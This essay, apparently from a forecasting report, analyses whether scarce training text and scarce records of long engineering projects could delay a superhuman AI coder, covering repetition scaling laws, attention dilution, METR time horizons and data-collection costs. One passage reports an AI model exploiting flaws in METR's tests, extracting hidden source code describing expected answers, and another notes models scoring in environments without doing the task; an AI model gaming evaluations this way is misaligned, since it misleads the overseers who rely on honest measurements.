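The estimate of 300 trillion tokens for public text already includes a factor of two to five for repetition. Dividing by that factor leaves roughly 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens, which is the appropriate range for *U*. Using 300 trillion instead would count the benefit of repetition twice.

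In this formula, more repetition can never increase the predicted loss. In practice it can increase the loss through overfitting, where a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula badly underestimates the loss of overfitted runs, for example after 44 epochs.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) therefore add a separate penalty. They count repeated tokens as fresh in the Chinchilla law and then, in the simplest version, add *P* × *R* × *N* / *U*, where *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repeat and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so it is greater for large models. To test this, they trained the model that each formula recommended for the same text and compute. With 500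 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven epochs. A fuller version of the new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model had a clearly lower loss. They also found that the penalty falls by about 70% with strong weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero during training.

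The most direct measurements are from September 2026. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with models of the same size that had read only fresh text. If a model that reads 10 billion tokens twice does as well as one that reads 19 billion fresh tokens once, the second pass was worth 9 billion fresh tokens, or 0.9 per repeated token. In their experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Further epochs were worth less, and the average value of the repeats fell to half after about

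2.7 × (*D* / *N*)<sup>0.24</sup>

epochs, where *D* counts all the tokens read, including repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter this is between five and six epochs. At Llama 3's ratio of 214 it is nearly ten. A developer that overtrains its models, and so runs out of fresh text sooner, can at least repeat the text more often.

Chai and Xiong offer an explanation for why earlier papers disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When the amount of distinct text stays fixed, the best number of epochs falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changes when the text grows along with the model. Today's largest developers are moving towards a fixed supply of text, so a repetition factor that was right in 2024 will probably be too high after the exhaustion date. However, the experiments used models far smaller than the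 leading ones, and nobody has published the same measurements at full scale.

### Spending compute to save data

Developers have usually tried to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. If compute keeps growing after text runs out, they will instead try to get the lowest loss from a given amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied this second problem by training on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute.

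With standard settings, more epochs and more parameters soon made the models worse, and the best loss was 3.75. The team then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level for their largest models, after which every increase in size helped. Extrapolating this trend to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43. The biggest gains came from ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, gave a loss of 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss.

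The 5.17 figure comes from extrapolating twice, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much text, so 3.75 is the safer number for an estimate. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but a developer can train one small model to imitate it. When Kim and colleagues did this with an ensemble of eight models, the small model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the improvement.

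If a saving of this size held for the whole stock of text, it would be like having 3.75 times as much text, which would last 1.4 years longer with datasets growing 2.5-fold a year. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and saw no sign that the saving shrinks, but the public stock of distinct text is tens of thousands of times larger.

For general web text, the full saving would also take far more compute than any known training run has used. The models in the best ensemble had seven parameters for every token of text, 140 times the usual ratio. At that ratio, a model trained on 100 trillion distinct tokens would have 700 trillion parameters, and a single pass through the text would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. That is about 800 times the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> used in the largest known training run, and the method needs several such models, each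 trained on the text many times. The full saving is therefore out of reach for general web text for years. It is much more plausible for small, specialised collections, where the same ratios require little compute.

In one experiment, the team continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model that used 73 billion. The team calls this a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of that reduction came from better training settings that the 73-billion-token run did not use, so the gain from ensembles alone is smaller. This may still be the paper's most relevant result for a delay model, because the data missing for a milestone is more likely to be a small specialised collection than another 100 trillion tokens of web pages.

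### Why lower loss is not the same as more skill

Loss is a good guide to skill among similar models. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end, yet the models with lower loss also made fewer mistakes on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. But a delay model has to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, and loss doesn't predict that precisely enough.

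A small change in loss can come with a large change in skill. Chinchilla was trained with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla's loss on ordinary web text was 3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Average loss is also not enough to predict results in individual subjects, since Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the test's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

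A model with lower loss can even do worse on tasks. Lovelace and colleagues also scored the models in their comparison on 19 language tasks. In two of three settings, the model recommended by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues had lower loss than the one recommended by the Chinchilla law, but did slightly worse on the tasks. These differences were only about 1% and could be noise, but they suggest that a penalty of 0.004 or 0.010 is too small to translate into any particular loss of skill.

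One problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the skill in question. Suppose that one token in 10,000 comes from records of long engineering projects, and that a model's loss on these tokens falls from 3 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002, too small a change to detect with any scaling law. If the test text contains no such records, the average loss doesn't change at all. The Chinchilla law can therefore help estimate the effect of having too little data, but it is of little use for estimating the effect of missing particular kinds of data, which may well be the more serious problem for long projects.

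Small differences in reliability also matter more on long tasks. If a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. The gap is smaller in real projects, because people and models can notice mistakes and correct them, but a modest improvement per step can still make a useless model useful.

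Finally, pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns in post-training, which now accounts for much of what models can do. The same gap affects measures of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach the pre-training loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, but adds that a fuller measure would also count what models can do in practice.

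The developer with 300 trillion tokens needed 1.7 times the planned compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would delay a milestone defined by a level of loss by about four months. The superhuman coder is instead defined by which coding tasks it can do and how fast it does them, and no published formula connects those to loss on web text. Four months is still a reasonable guess at the delay from a shortage of ordinary text, but it doesn't cover the time a developer would wait for records of work that nobody has yet written down.

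## Estimating the need for records of long projects

Some of the longest estimates of delay come from a 2025 critique of the AI 2027 forecast, which concluded that a lack of workflow records could delay the superhuman coder by anything from a few years to several decades. The argument is that a superhuman coder must work reliably on projects that last for months, and AI models learn what their training examples show. Hardly any full records of such projects exist, so people will have to make them, and a six-month project takes six months to record.

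### The case for whole records

The definition of the superhuman coder doesn't specify the length of a project, but coding tasks in AI research are often part of a long one. Suppose a team is trying to make training faster. In week 3 an engineer changes the program that loads the data, and in week 11 that change causes two experiments that should agree to give different results. An engineer who remembers making the change may find the fault in an hour, while a model that treats the problem as a new task could spend days looking in the wrong place. The final code contains the repaired program, but it doesn't show that the program was wrong for two months or how the engineer came to suspect the change.

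The history of language models fits the claim that they learn what their examples show. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* recounts that early models could write recipes and summarise news, which are plentiful on the web, but failed at coding and mathematics. They improved after developers gathered good data on those subjects. The Qwen2.5-Math team, for example, collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematics, some of it synthetic. The essay credits data with most of the improvement in mathematics, but models also grew larger over the same years, and it describes no experiment that separates the effect of data from that of size.

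The argument also requires the examples to be about as long as the project itself. The critique supports this with an analogy. A model that had read only three-word phrases would not learn to write a coherent page, so a model that has read documents of a few thousand tokens may not learn to run a million-token project. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a document of a few thousand tokens can already contain a plan, a mistake and its correction, while three-word phrases contain almost none of the grammar that a page needs.

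Ordinary software also has more records of long projects than the claim that they hardly exist suggests. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* counts 28 million public repositories (project folders that keep a history of every change), and programmers add over a billion changes a year. Many of these histories cover years of work and include discussions of what went wrong, but they seldom include the experiments that an engineer ran and abandoned, or the reasons for trying one thing before another. Scientific papers similarly report results and leave out most of the failed measurements. Transformer makes the broader point that much of the knowledge AI would need exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has run yet.

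Even Davidson, at Forethought, accepts a version of this argument. What models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to carry over poorly to other tasks. If that continues, he writes, developers may have to build data for most parts of the AI research workflow, for example by recording researchers' screens. But the data he describes covers separate parts of the work, which makes it easier to get than records of whole projects.

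### How much a six-month project involves

AI 2027 associated the superhuman coder with real projects of about six months. A rough estimate of how much an engineer reads during such a project gives the size of one record. The table converts words to tokens at 1.5 tokens per word, slightly more than the ratio for ordinary prose.

| Material | Assumption | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 100 papers of 30 pages, 500 words a page, one fifth read | 300,000 | 450,000 |
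| Code | 20,000 lines of 10 words | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Experiment logs | 5 small runs a day of 1,000 words, and one medium run every 3 days of 5,000 words, for 180 days | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Feedback from colleagues | 500 words on each small run and 1,000 on each medium run | 510,000 | 765,000 |
| Total | | 2,210,000 | 3,315,000 |

The 2025 critique made the same assumptions but arrived at about 2.4 million tokens because of arithmetic errors. It put the logs at 0.8 million words, although its inputs multiply to 1.2 million. It also understated the feedback and counted each word of code as one token. It then assumed that summaries could replace half of the material, which left about 1 million tokens. Half of the corrected total is about 1.7 million.

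The correction changes the total less than the assumptions do. If the engineer works on only 125 of the 180 days, the total falls to 2.5 million tokens. If each small run prints 10,000 words instead of 1,000, the total rises to more than 15 million, though no engineer would read all of it. A few million tokens is a reasonable estimate however fast the work goes. A superhuman coder working 30 times as fast as an engineer would finish the project in six days but would have about as much to read.

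Counting tokens would miss this shortage, because the scarce resource is recorded projects. A thousand such records would contain 3.3 billion tokens, which is tiny by pre-training standards. A million would contain 3.3 trillion, about a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3, but a million six-month projects represent half a million years of work.

### Whether attention must thin out

The critique also gives a mathematical reason why models will struggle with inputs of this length. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The model gives each of the *N* tokens in view a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

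weight of token *i* = e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s*<sub>*N*</sub></sup>).

Because the weights add up to 1, the average weight is 1/*N*, which shrinks as the input gets longer. The critique concludes that attention to any important token must thin out as well. But a small average is compatible with one very large weight. Suppose that one token's score is higher than all the others by *d*, and that the others are tied. Its weight is then

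e<sup>*d*</sup> / (e<sup>*d*</sup> + *N* − 1),

which equals one half when *d* = ln(*N* − 1), or very nearly ln *N*. The logarithm grows slowly, so a much longer input requires only a slightly larger lead.

| Tokens in view | Lead needed for half the weight | Weight if the lead stays at 11.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 11.8 | 51% |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 12% |
| 3.3 million | 15.0 | 4% |

Training can solve dilution, because the formula allows a model to learn a lead of 15. But a model that has learned leads of about 12, because that was enough for its training inputs, will lose focus on longer inputs, as the last column shows.

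The similarity of tokens may cause more trouble than their number. A six-month project contains many versions of the same file, and an outdated version looks almost exactly like the current one. If ten versions get the same attention score, the current version receives only a tenth of their combined weight. To give it 90%, the model must score it 4.4 (ln 81) higher than each of the others, which it can do only if it has learned to recognise the current version. Examples from long projects would be a natural way to teach this, though short exercises with several versions of a file might also work.

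Models have often performed much worse on long inputs than their stated limits suggest. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, accepts a million tokens, but its accuracy on recall questions was only about 60% at 128,000 tokens. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* says that models still struggle with long contexts and attributes this to the scarcity of long examples on the internet, though it offers no measurements.

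A test from November 2026 comes closer to real work. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave AI agents up to eight hours for each task in fields from chip design to law, and the best one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded at 12% of the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. In finance, where the agent had to find the relevant information among thousands of files, only one model scored above zero. Long inputs are only one possible cause of these failures. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered some models' scores. The companies that wrote the tasks sell training data, so they benefit if models seem to need more of it.

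A model may not need to fit the whole project in its context window. Engineers can't keep a million tokens in mind, so they take notes, search old messages and reread the part of the code they are changing. An AI agent can do the same with summaries and a search tool, but it still has to learn what to write down in week 3 for use in week 11. The strongest argument for workflow records is that models need them to learn this skill, and the size of the context window matters less.

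### What METR's time horizons show

The time horizon has kept growing so far. If models needed long records to do long tasks, we might expect it to stall once tasks became longer than the available examples. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon was about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and, in the original version of the measure, two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 that August. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, it was at least 16 hours, which is four doublings in little more than a year.

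The later values are much less certain than the early ones. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, according to METR's release notes (2026). Errors in the estimated task lengths might also have inflated the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR (2026) could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce 16 hours to about 11, which is still far above the figure for early 2025.

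Cheating adds further uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A six-month project is about 26 working weeks, so reaching it from one week takes about 4.7 doublings. At that pace,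 the horizon would reach six months in about 17 months, or early 2028.

The AI 2027 forecasters thought the superhuman coder might need a much longer horizon on METR's tasks, about ten years, because real projects are messier. Going from one week to ten years takes about nine doublings, or 32 months at the same pace. Both dates depend on the trend continuing, which those who argue for workflow records dispute.

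A shortage of long records, then, has not visibly slowed progress on software tasks that take up to about a week and can be checked automatically. One explanation is that developers didn't need such records. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, and a model could practise both on short tasks. METR excludes tasks that are just many short ones in a row, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The models have therefore made progress on work whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

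Another explanation is that developers did need the records and obtained them. AI companies don't disclose their training data, and their own engineers produce records of coding work every day. They may also have trained on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. In that case, part of the rise in horizons would confirm that models learn what is in their training data. Still, a few familiar tasks can't account for a trend that goes back to 2019, and METR found similar exponential growth in other fields.

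The kind of task seems to matter as well as its length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length were the main obstacle, we would expect mixed results on most of them. Gaps in the training data could produce this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty unrelated to data.

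Tasks that require judgement give the critics better evidence. For one such task in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Few step-by-step records exist of this sort of work, but it is also hard to check automatically, so the result doesn't show whether developers lack records or lack a reliable way to reward good work. The superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments that others have chosen, so it may need less of this judgement than a full AI researcher would.

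Results from inside AI companies are even weaker than benchmark results. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. After dividing by ten, the benchmark horizons are still three to four times too long. Experts are faster partly because they know the project's history, which a workflow record contains. But a company could also give the model that history to read at the start of a task, without training on it.

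Progress at Anthropic suggests that no shortage is holding the company back much at present. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is evidence against a severe data shortage in the near term, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, which could slow progress without preventing it. Outsiders also can't check the finding properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

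### How many records a developer needs

Anyone who accepts the argument has to estimate how many usable project records a developer needs for the milestone. A record is usable if it covers a project of the right kind from start to finish, includes the steps and the feedback, and reliably shows whether the project succeeded. A record of a failed project can be usable if the developer knows that the project failed, but otherwise the model may learn to repeat the mistakes.

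Human learning suggests a low estimate of how many project records a model needs. An engineer who works for ten years on six-month projects completes 20 of them, and many engineers are excellent well before then. But today's models need far more examples than people do. Depue suggests in *A Stargate for Data* that a language model might need the equivalent of hundreds of textbooks to learn a topic that a person learns from one. If the same ratio held for projects, a model would need several thousand records instead of 20.

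Davidson's article contains figures at both ends of the range. He describes the sceptics as believing that AI needs "millions of trajectories of every job", where a trajectory is a recorded attempt at a task. He expects later algorithms to need no more examples than a person does, and he imagines recording 300 years of experience for each job, equivalent to 600 six-month projects. The table converts these figures into six-month records, taking Depue's "hundreds" as 300 and six months as about 1,040 working hours.

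| Basis for the estimate | Six-month records |
|---|---|
| One engineer's ten-year career | 20 |
| 300 years of recorded work | 600 |
| A million attempts of one hour each | about 1,000 |
| 300 times one engineer's career | 6,000 |
| A million attempts of six months each | 1,000,000 |

A million trajectories can mean a thousand records or a million, depending on how long each record is. Because this ambiguity alone accounts for a factor of a thousand, estimators should always state the length of a record along with the number.

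Even with the length fixed at six months, the number remains very uncertain. It helps to divide it into two parts:

records needed = kinds of project × records per kind.

AI research includes many kinds of project, such as speeding up training code or building a system to clean data. The number of kinds the records need to cover depends on how much of what a model learns from one kind it can reuse for another. Ten kinds may be enough if the skills overlap heavily, but it may take a hundred if they don't. The number of records needed per kind depends on what they have to teach. A model that can already do every step and only needs to learn how to plan and keep notes might need only ten, while one that has to learn the steps themselves from the records might need a thousand.

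With these purely illustrative ranges, a developer would need between 100 and 100,000 records, again a factor of a thousand. The low end fits the evidence that horizons have grown quickly without any known collection of long records, while the high end fits the poor results on judgement and real office work. A developer could narrow the range by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 project records and testing each copy on long projects it hasn't seen. Until someone publishes such results, METR's horizons are the closest substitute, but they measure much shorter work.

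The range spans several orders of magnitude, so its natural midpoint is the geometric mean, about 3,000 records, rather than the arithmetic mean, about 50,000. If each record covers six months of one engineer's work, 3,000 records contain 1,500 years of work, and the full range is 50 to 50,000 years.

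## Estimating how fast data can be collected

A thousand engineers can record a thousand years of work in a single year, so even 50,000 years of project records might take only a few years to collect. If everyone works at the same time,

collection time = records needed / (workers × records per worker per year × usable share) + set-up time.

The number of records to collect is the number needed minus any suitable ones the developer already has. At the top of the range, the developer needs 100,000 records of six-month projects. According to the 2025 critique, AI 2027 assumed that AI companies would pay 20,000 people to record themselves doing long tasks. Each person can complete two six-month projects a year, so if half of the records are usable, they would produce 20,000 × 2 × ½ = 20,000 usable records a year. Collecting 100,000 would take five years, plus set-up time.

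A usable share of one half is plausible because long records are easy to spoil. If 10% of the remaining projects lose their recording each month because someone quits or the company cancels the work, only 53% are still being recorded after six months and 28% after a year. Some of those records will have gaps or show poor work.

Set-up includes writing the recording software, getting permission and hiring. If the developer hires the 20,000 people evenly over two years, the workforce averages 10,000 over those two years, so collection takes six years instead of five.

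### The minimum recording time

Collecting 3,000 records, the geometric midpoint of the range, would take six months rather than the eight weeks the formula gives, because a six-month project takes six months to record however many people the developer hires. If all 20,000 people start on the same day, they deliver about 10,000 usable records together six months later. Any number up to about 10,000 therefore takes six months, while 100,000 takes ten rounds, or five years as before. An estimator should round the formula's answer up to a whole number of six-month rounds.

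The first round may also fail. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and the first attempt wouldn't work. If developers discover only at the end that the recordings left out something important, they need another six months. Three attempts would take a year and a half no matter how many workers were recorded, though trials on shorter projects should catch some of the mistakes.

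A developer can avoid the wait by reconstructing finished projects from old messages, code histories and experiment logs. The reconstructions would be cheaper and available sooner, but would have many of the same gaps as public code histories.

### Why one estimate gives months and another years

Davidson's article for Forethought estimates a much shorter time. He imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras for four months. That would produce 333 years of experience, which he rounds to 300. The table expresses his estimate as 600 six-month records and swaps some of its assumptions with those of the five-year example. It leaves out set-up time.

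| Workers | Records needed | Usable share | Time by the formula | Time in whole six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100,000 | one half | 5 years | 5 years |
| 20,000 | 600 | one half | 11 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 600 | all | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 600 | one half | 7.2 months | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | one half | 100 years | 100 years |

The two estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of records. Davidson describes the period after a software intelligence explosion, when he expects AI to learn from as little experience as a person does. The five-year example assumes AI that learns more like today's models. Davidson's 1,000 people would take a century to collect 100,000 records.

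Davidson also counts experience of any kind, whereas the critique counts complete projects. His four months of recording wouldn't capture any six-month project from start to finish. That doesn't matter if a model can learn from parts of projects, as an apprentice who joins halfway through does, but it does if the model has to see how a decision in the first month turned out in the sixth.

His estimate also covers one job and assumes that "the whole world worked together". Covering a thousand jobs would take a million people with cameras, although they could record their ordinary work instead of stopping work to make training data.

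### What AI companies buy

OpenAI's Project Mercury is an example of a company buying expert demonstrations. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports, based on documents seen by Bloomberg, that the project paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took a test on financial statements and another on modelling. Each contractor was expected to submit one model a week and had to correct any faults a reviewer found before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

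A hundred people working at that pace would make about 5,000 models a year, but only 200 records of six-month projects. Short pieces of work are much easier to buy, and a reviewer can return a faulty one within days.

Companies also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic or rubric-based checks. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 new companies that build them. It reports that website replicas often cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI bought hundreds to develop ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks that run inside these environments cost $200 to $2,000 each. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

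An environment is quicker to produce than a long record because a person only has to build the task, and the model supplies the attempts. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, in which one engineer spends a week on each. At that rate, an engineer could make about 50 environments a year, whereas a person can produce only two six-month records. Whether enough short tasks can teach a model to run a long project depends on how well practice in environments generalises.

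Screen recordings are a third source, and they could capture ordinary work without anyone building a task. The best-documented attempt is Meta's programme to record its own employees, which had problems within months.

### How much work money can buy

Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, gives an idea of existing capacity. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that more than 30,000 contractors worked through Mercor and together earned over $1.5 million a day. That is only about $50 per person per day. Since they can earn up to $100 an hour, most of them must have worked very little on a typical day.

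The business has since grown. Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, about two-thirds of which goes to contractors, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At $100 an hour, that share would pay for about 6,400 full-time workers, or twice as many at $50. A workforce of 20,000 would therefore be large but not absurd. However, much of the work is judging models' answers, which doesn't require anyone to stay on one project for six months.

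Investors seem to expect further growth. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese model developers as clients, who would presumably compete for some of the same experts. But Davidson warns in a note to his article that sellers' revenues greatly overstate how much top-level expertise goes into the leading models. Forethought attributes this to the sellers' margins, work that needs no expert, and customers outside the leading AI companies.

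At Project Mercury's rate, 20,000 full-time workers would cost $6.2 billion a year, or $31 billion over five years. The annual cost is about a third of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Five years of recording would be a very large purchase, but the richest companies could probably pay for it if they thought it would work.

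Companies also use compute to make data, and that spending doesn't show up in the sellers' revenues. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, but nobody outside the company knows how much went to data.

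### Finding experts and checking their work

People who sell environments disagree about whether experts are scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking quality is harder. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that the supply of top red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) limits his company's work. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) go further in *Sweatshop data is over* and call experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck to AI progress. They want full-time specialists to work on environments for months, which is what their company, Mechanize, sells.

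Each of these claims may be true of a different field. There are many accountants and few top red teamers, and AI research is probably closer to red teaming. If only 2,000 suitable people agreed to take part, the data collection that took five years in the example would take 50. AI companies can enlarge the pool by recording their own engineers at work, but only up to the number they employ.

More money also doesn't make quality easier to judge, and McIntyre warns that developers who go too fast will "just produce slop". A model may find a way to score highly in an environment without doing the task, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said preventing this takes many revisions. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, since a model learns nothing from one it always fails or always passes. Some contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work they are supposed to demonstrate.

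Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a poor task can waste $2,400 of compute, which is more than most tasks cost. It assumes that a developer uses the task in five training runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay more for tasks, though it would profit if they did. The estimate is too high if a developer's own compute costs less than $15 per million tokens, but at anything near that cost, the developer gains little by saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task.

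Long records are even harder to check. Suppose a reviewer needs a week to judge one six-month project. The 20,000 workers finish 40,000 projects a year, so the developer needs about 800 full-time reviewers, who should know the work at least as well as the people they review. Some mistakes appear only after a project ends, for example when a program fails under heavier use.

### Work that cannot be hurried

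Some records take much longer to collect than the work they describe, because the result comes late. A manager may choose a strategy in a week and learn three years later whether it succeeded. If a model needs to learn from the outcome, recording that decision takes at least three years. The wait can be even longer in medicine, and Transformer mentions that an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which drugs slow ageing.

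Reed argues that this problem affects most of the economy. For most tasks, he says, the available text describes the work but doesn't record the steps. The missing data comes only from doing the work among real customers and competitors, so even a perfect learner would have to wait for it. His argument is strongest for tasks such as raising money for a company, where success depends on how other people respond. It is weaker for coding, which Reed himself treats as the obvious exception. The superhuman coder would mostly avoid this problem, although some of its experiments would still involve training runs that last weeks or months.

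### Firms that refuse to share their data

Many useful records belong to companies that have good reasons not to share them. If a firm lets an AI company train on its methods, the resulting model may also help its competitors. Davidson says that companies refuse by strong default today, and that the most successful pitch to business customers is a promise never to train on their data.

He expects the refusals to end because both sides could gain from a deal. An AI company could pay a firm more than the firm ever expects to earn from its secrets, perhaps in the AI company's shares, and still profit by using the data across the economy. If the firm won't sell, the AI company could agree to use the data to train a model that works only for that firm, so the firm would keep its advantage, now partly in the form of an AI system.

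Davidson admits that learning would be slower this way than with pooled data, and the collection formula shows by how much. If a firm has 50 people in a job, they would need almost seven years to produce the 333 years of experience that 1,000 people produce in four months. If a model had already learned most of the job elsewhere and needed only ten years of experience from this firm, the 50 people could supply it in ten weeks. Exclusive arrangements therefore solve the problem quickly only if AI has become very good at learning from little data.

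A sale at a high price may also fail when several firms each hold part of the data the AI company needs. A footnote in the Forethought article gives an example with three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they earned before. A firm that expects the others to sell does better by holding out for $4 than by taking a $3 share of the $9. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. Reed thinks owners of data have much more power than they realise and should use it.

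Davidson grants several other objections. Firms may not trust the AI company to honor an exclusive agreement. Some chief executives will refuse because they want to keep running their own business, and others will be slow to adopt new technology. Employees may resist helping to train their replacement, and the law may delay some uses of customer data.

### Employees and privacy

Meta's experience shows how serious some of these objections can be. The company owned the computers, employed the people and trained the models, so it didn't need another firm's consent, but its Model Capability Initiative still met immediate opposition. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, a memo by the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May,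 a month after the announcement.

At first, employees could not opt out. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the recordings to replace them. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that after 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and ask for an exemption. Pausing protects privacy but leaves gaps in the recordings.

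*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had stopped the programme after exposing sensitive data to its whole staff. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the protest grew to over 1,800 signatures, and cites a Business Insider report that the programme was still suspended after two months. Meta said that taking part would be voluntary if the programme resumed, and hasn't disclosed whether it trained any model on the data. The programme started in 2026 and ran for less than six months, so it can't have recorded a whole six-month project.

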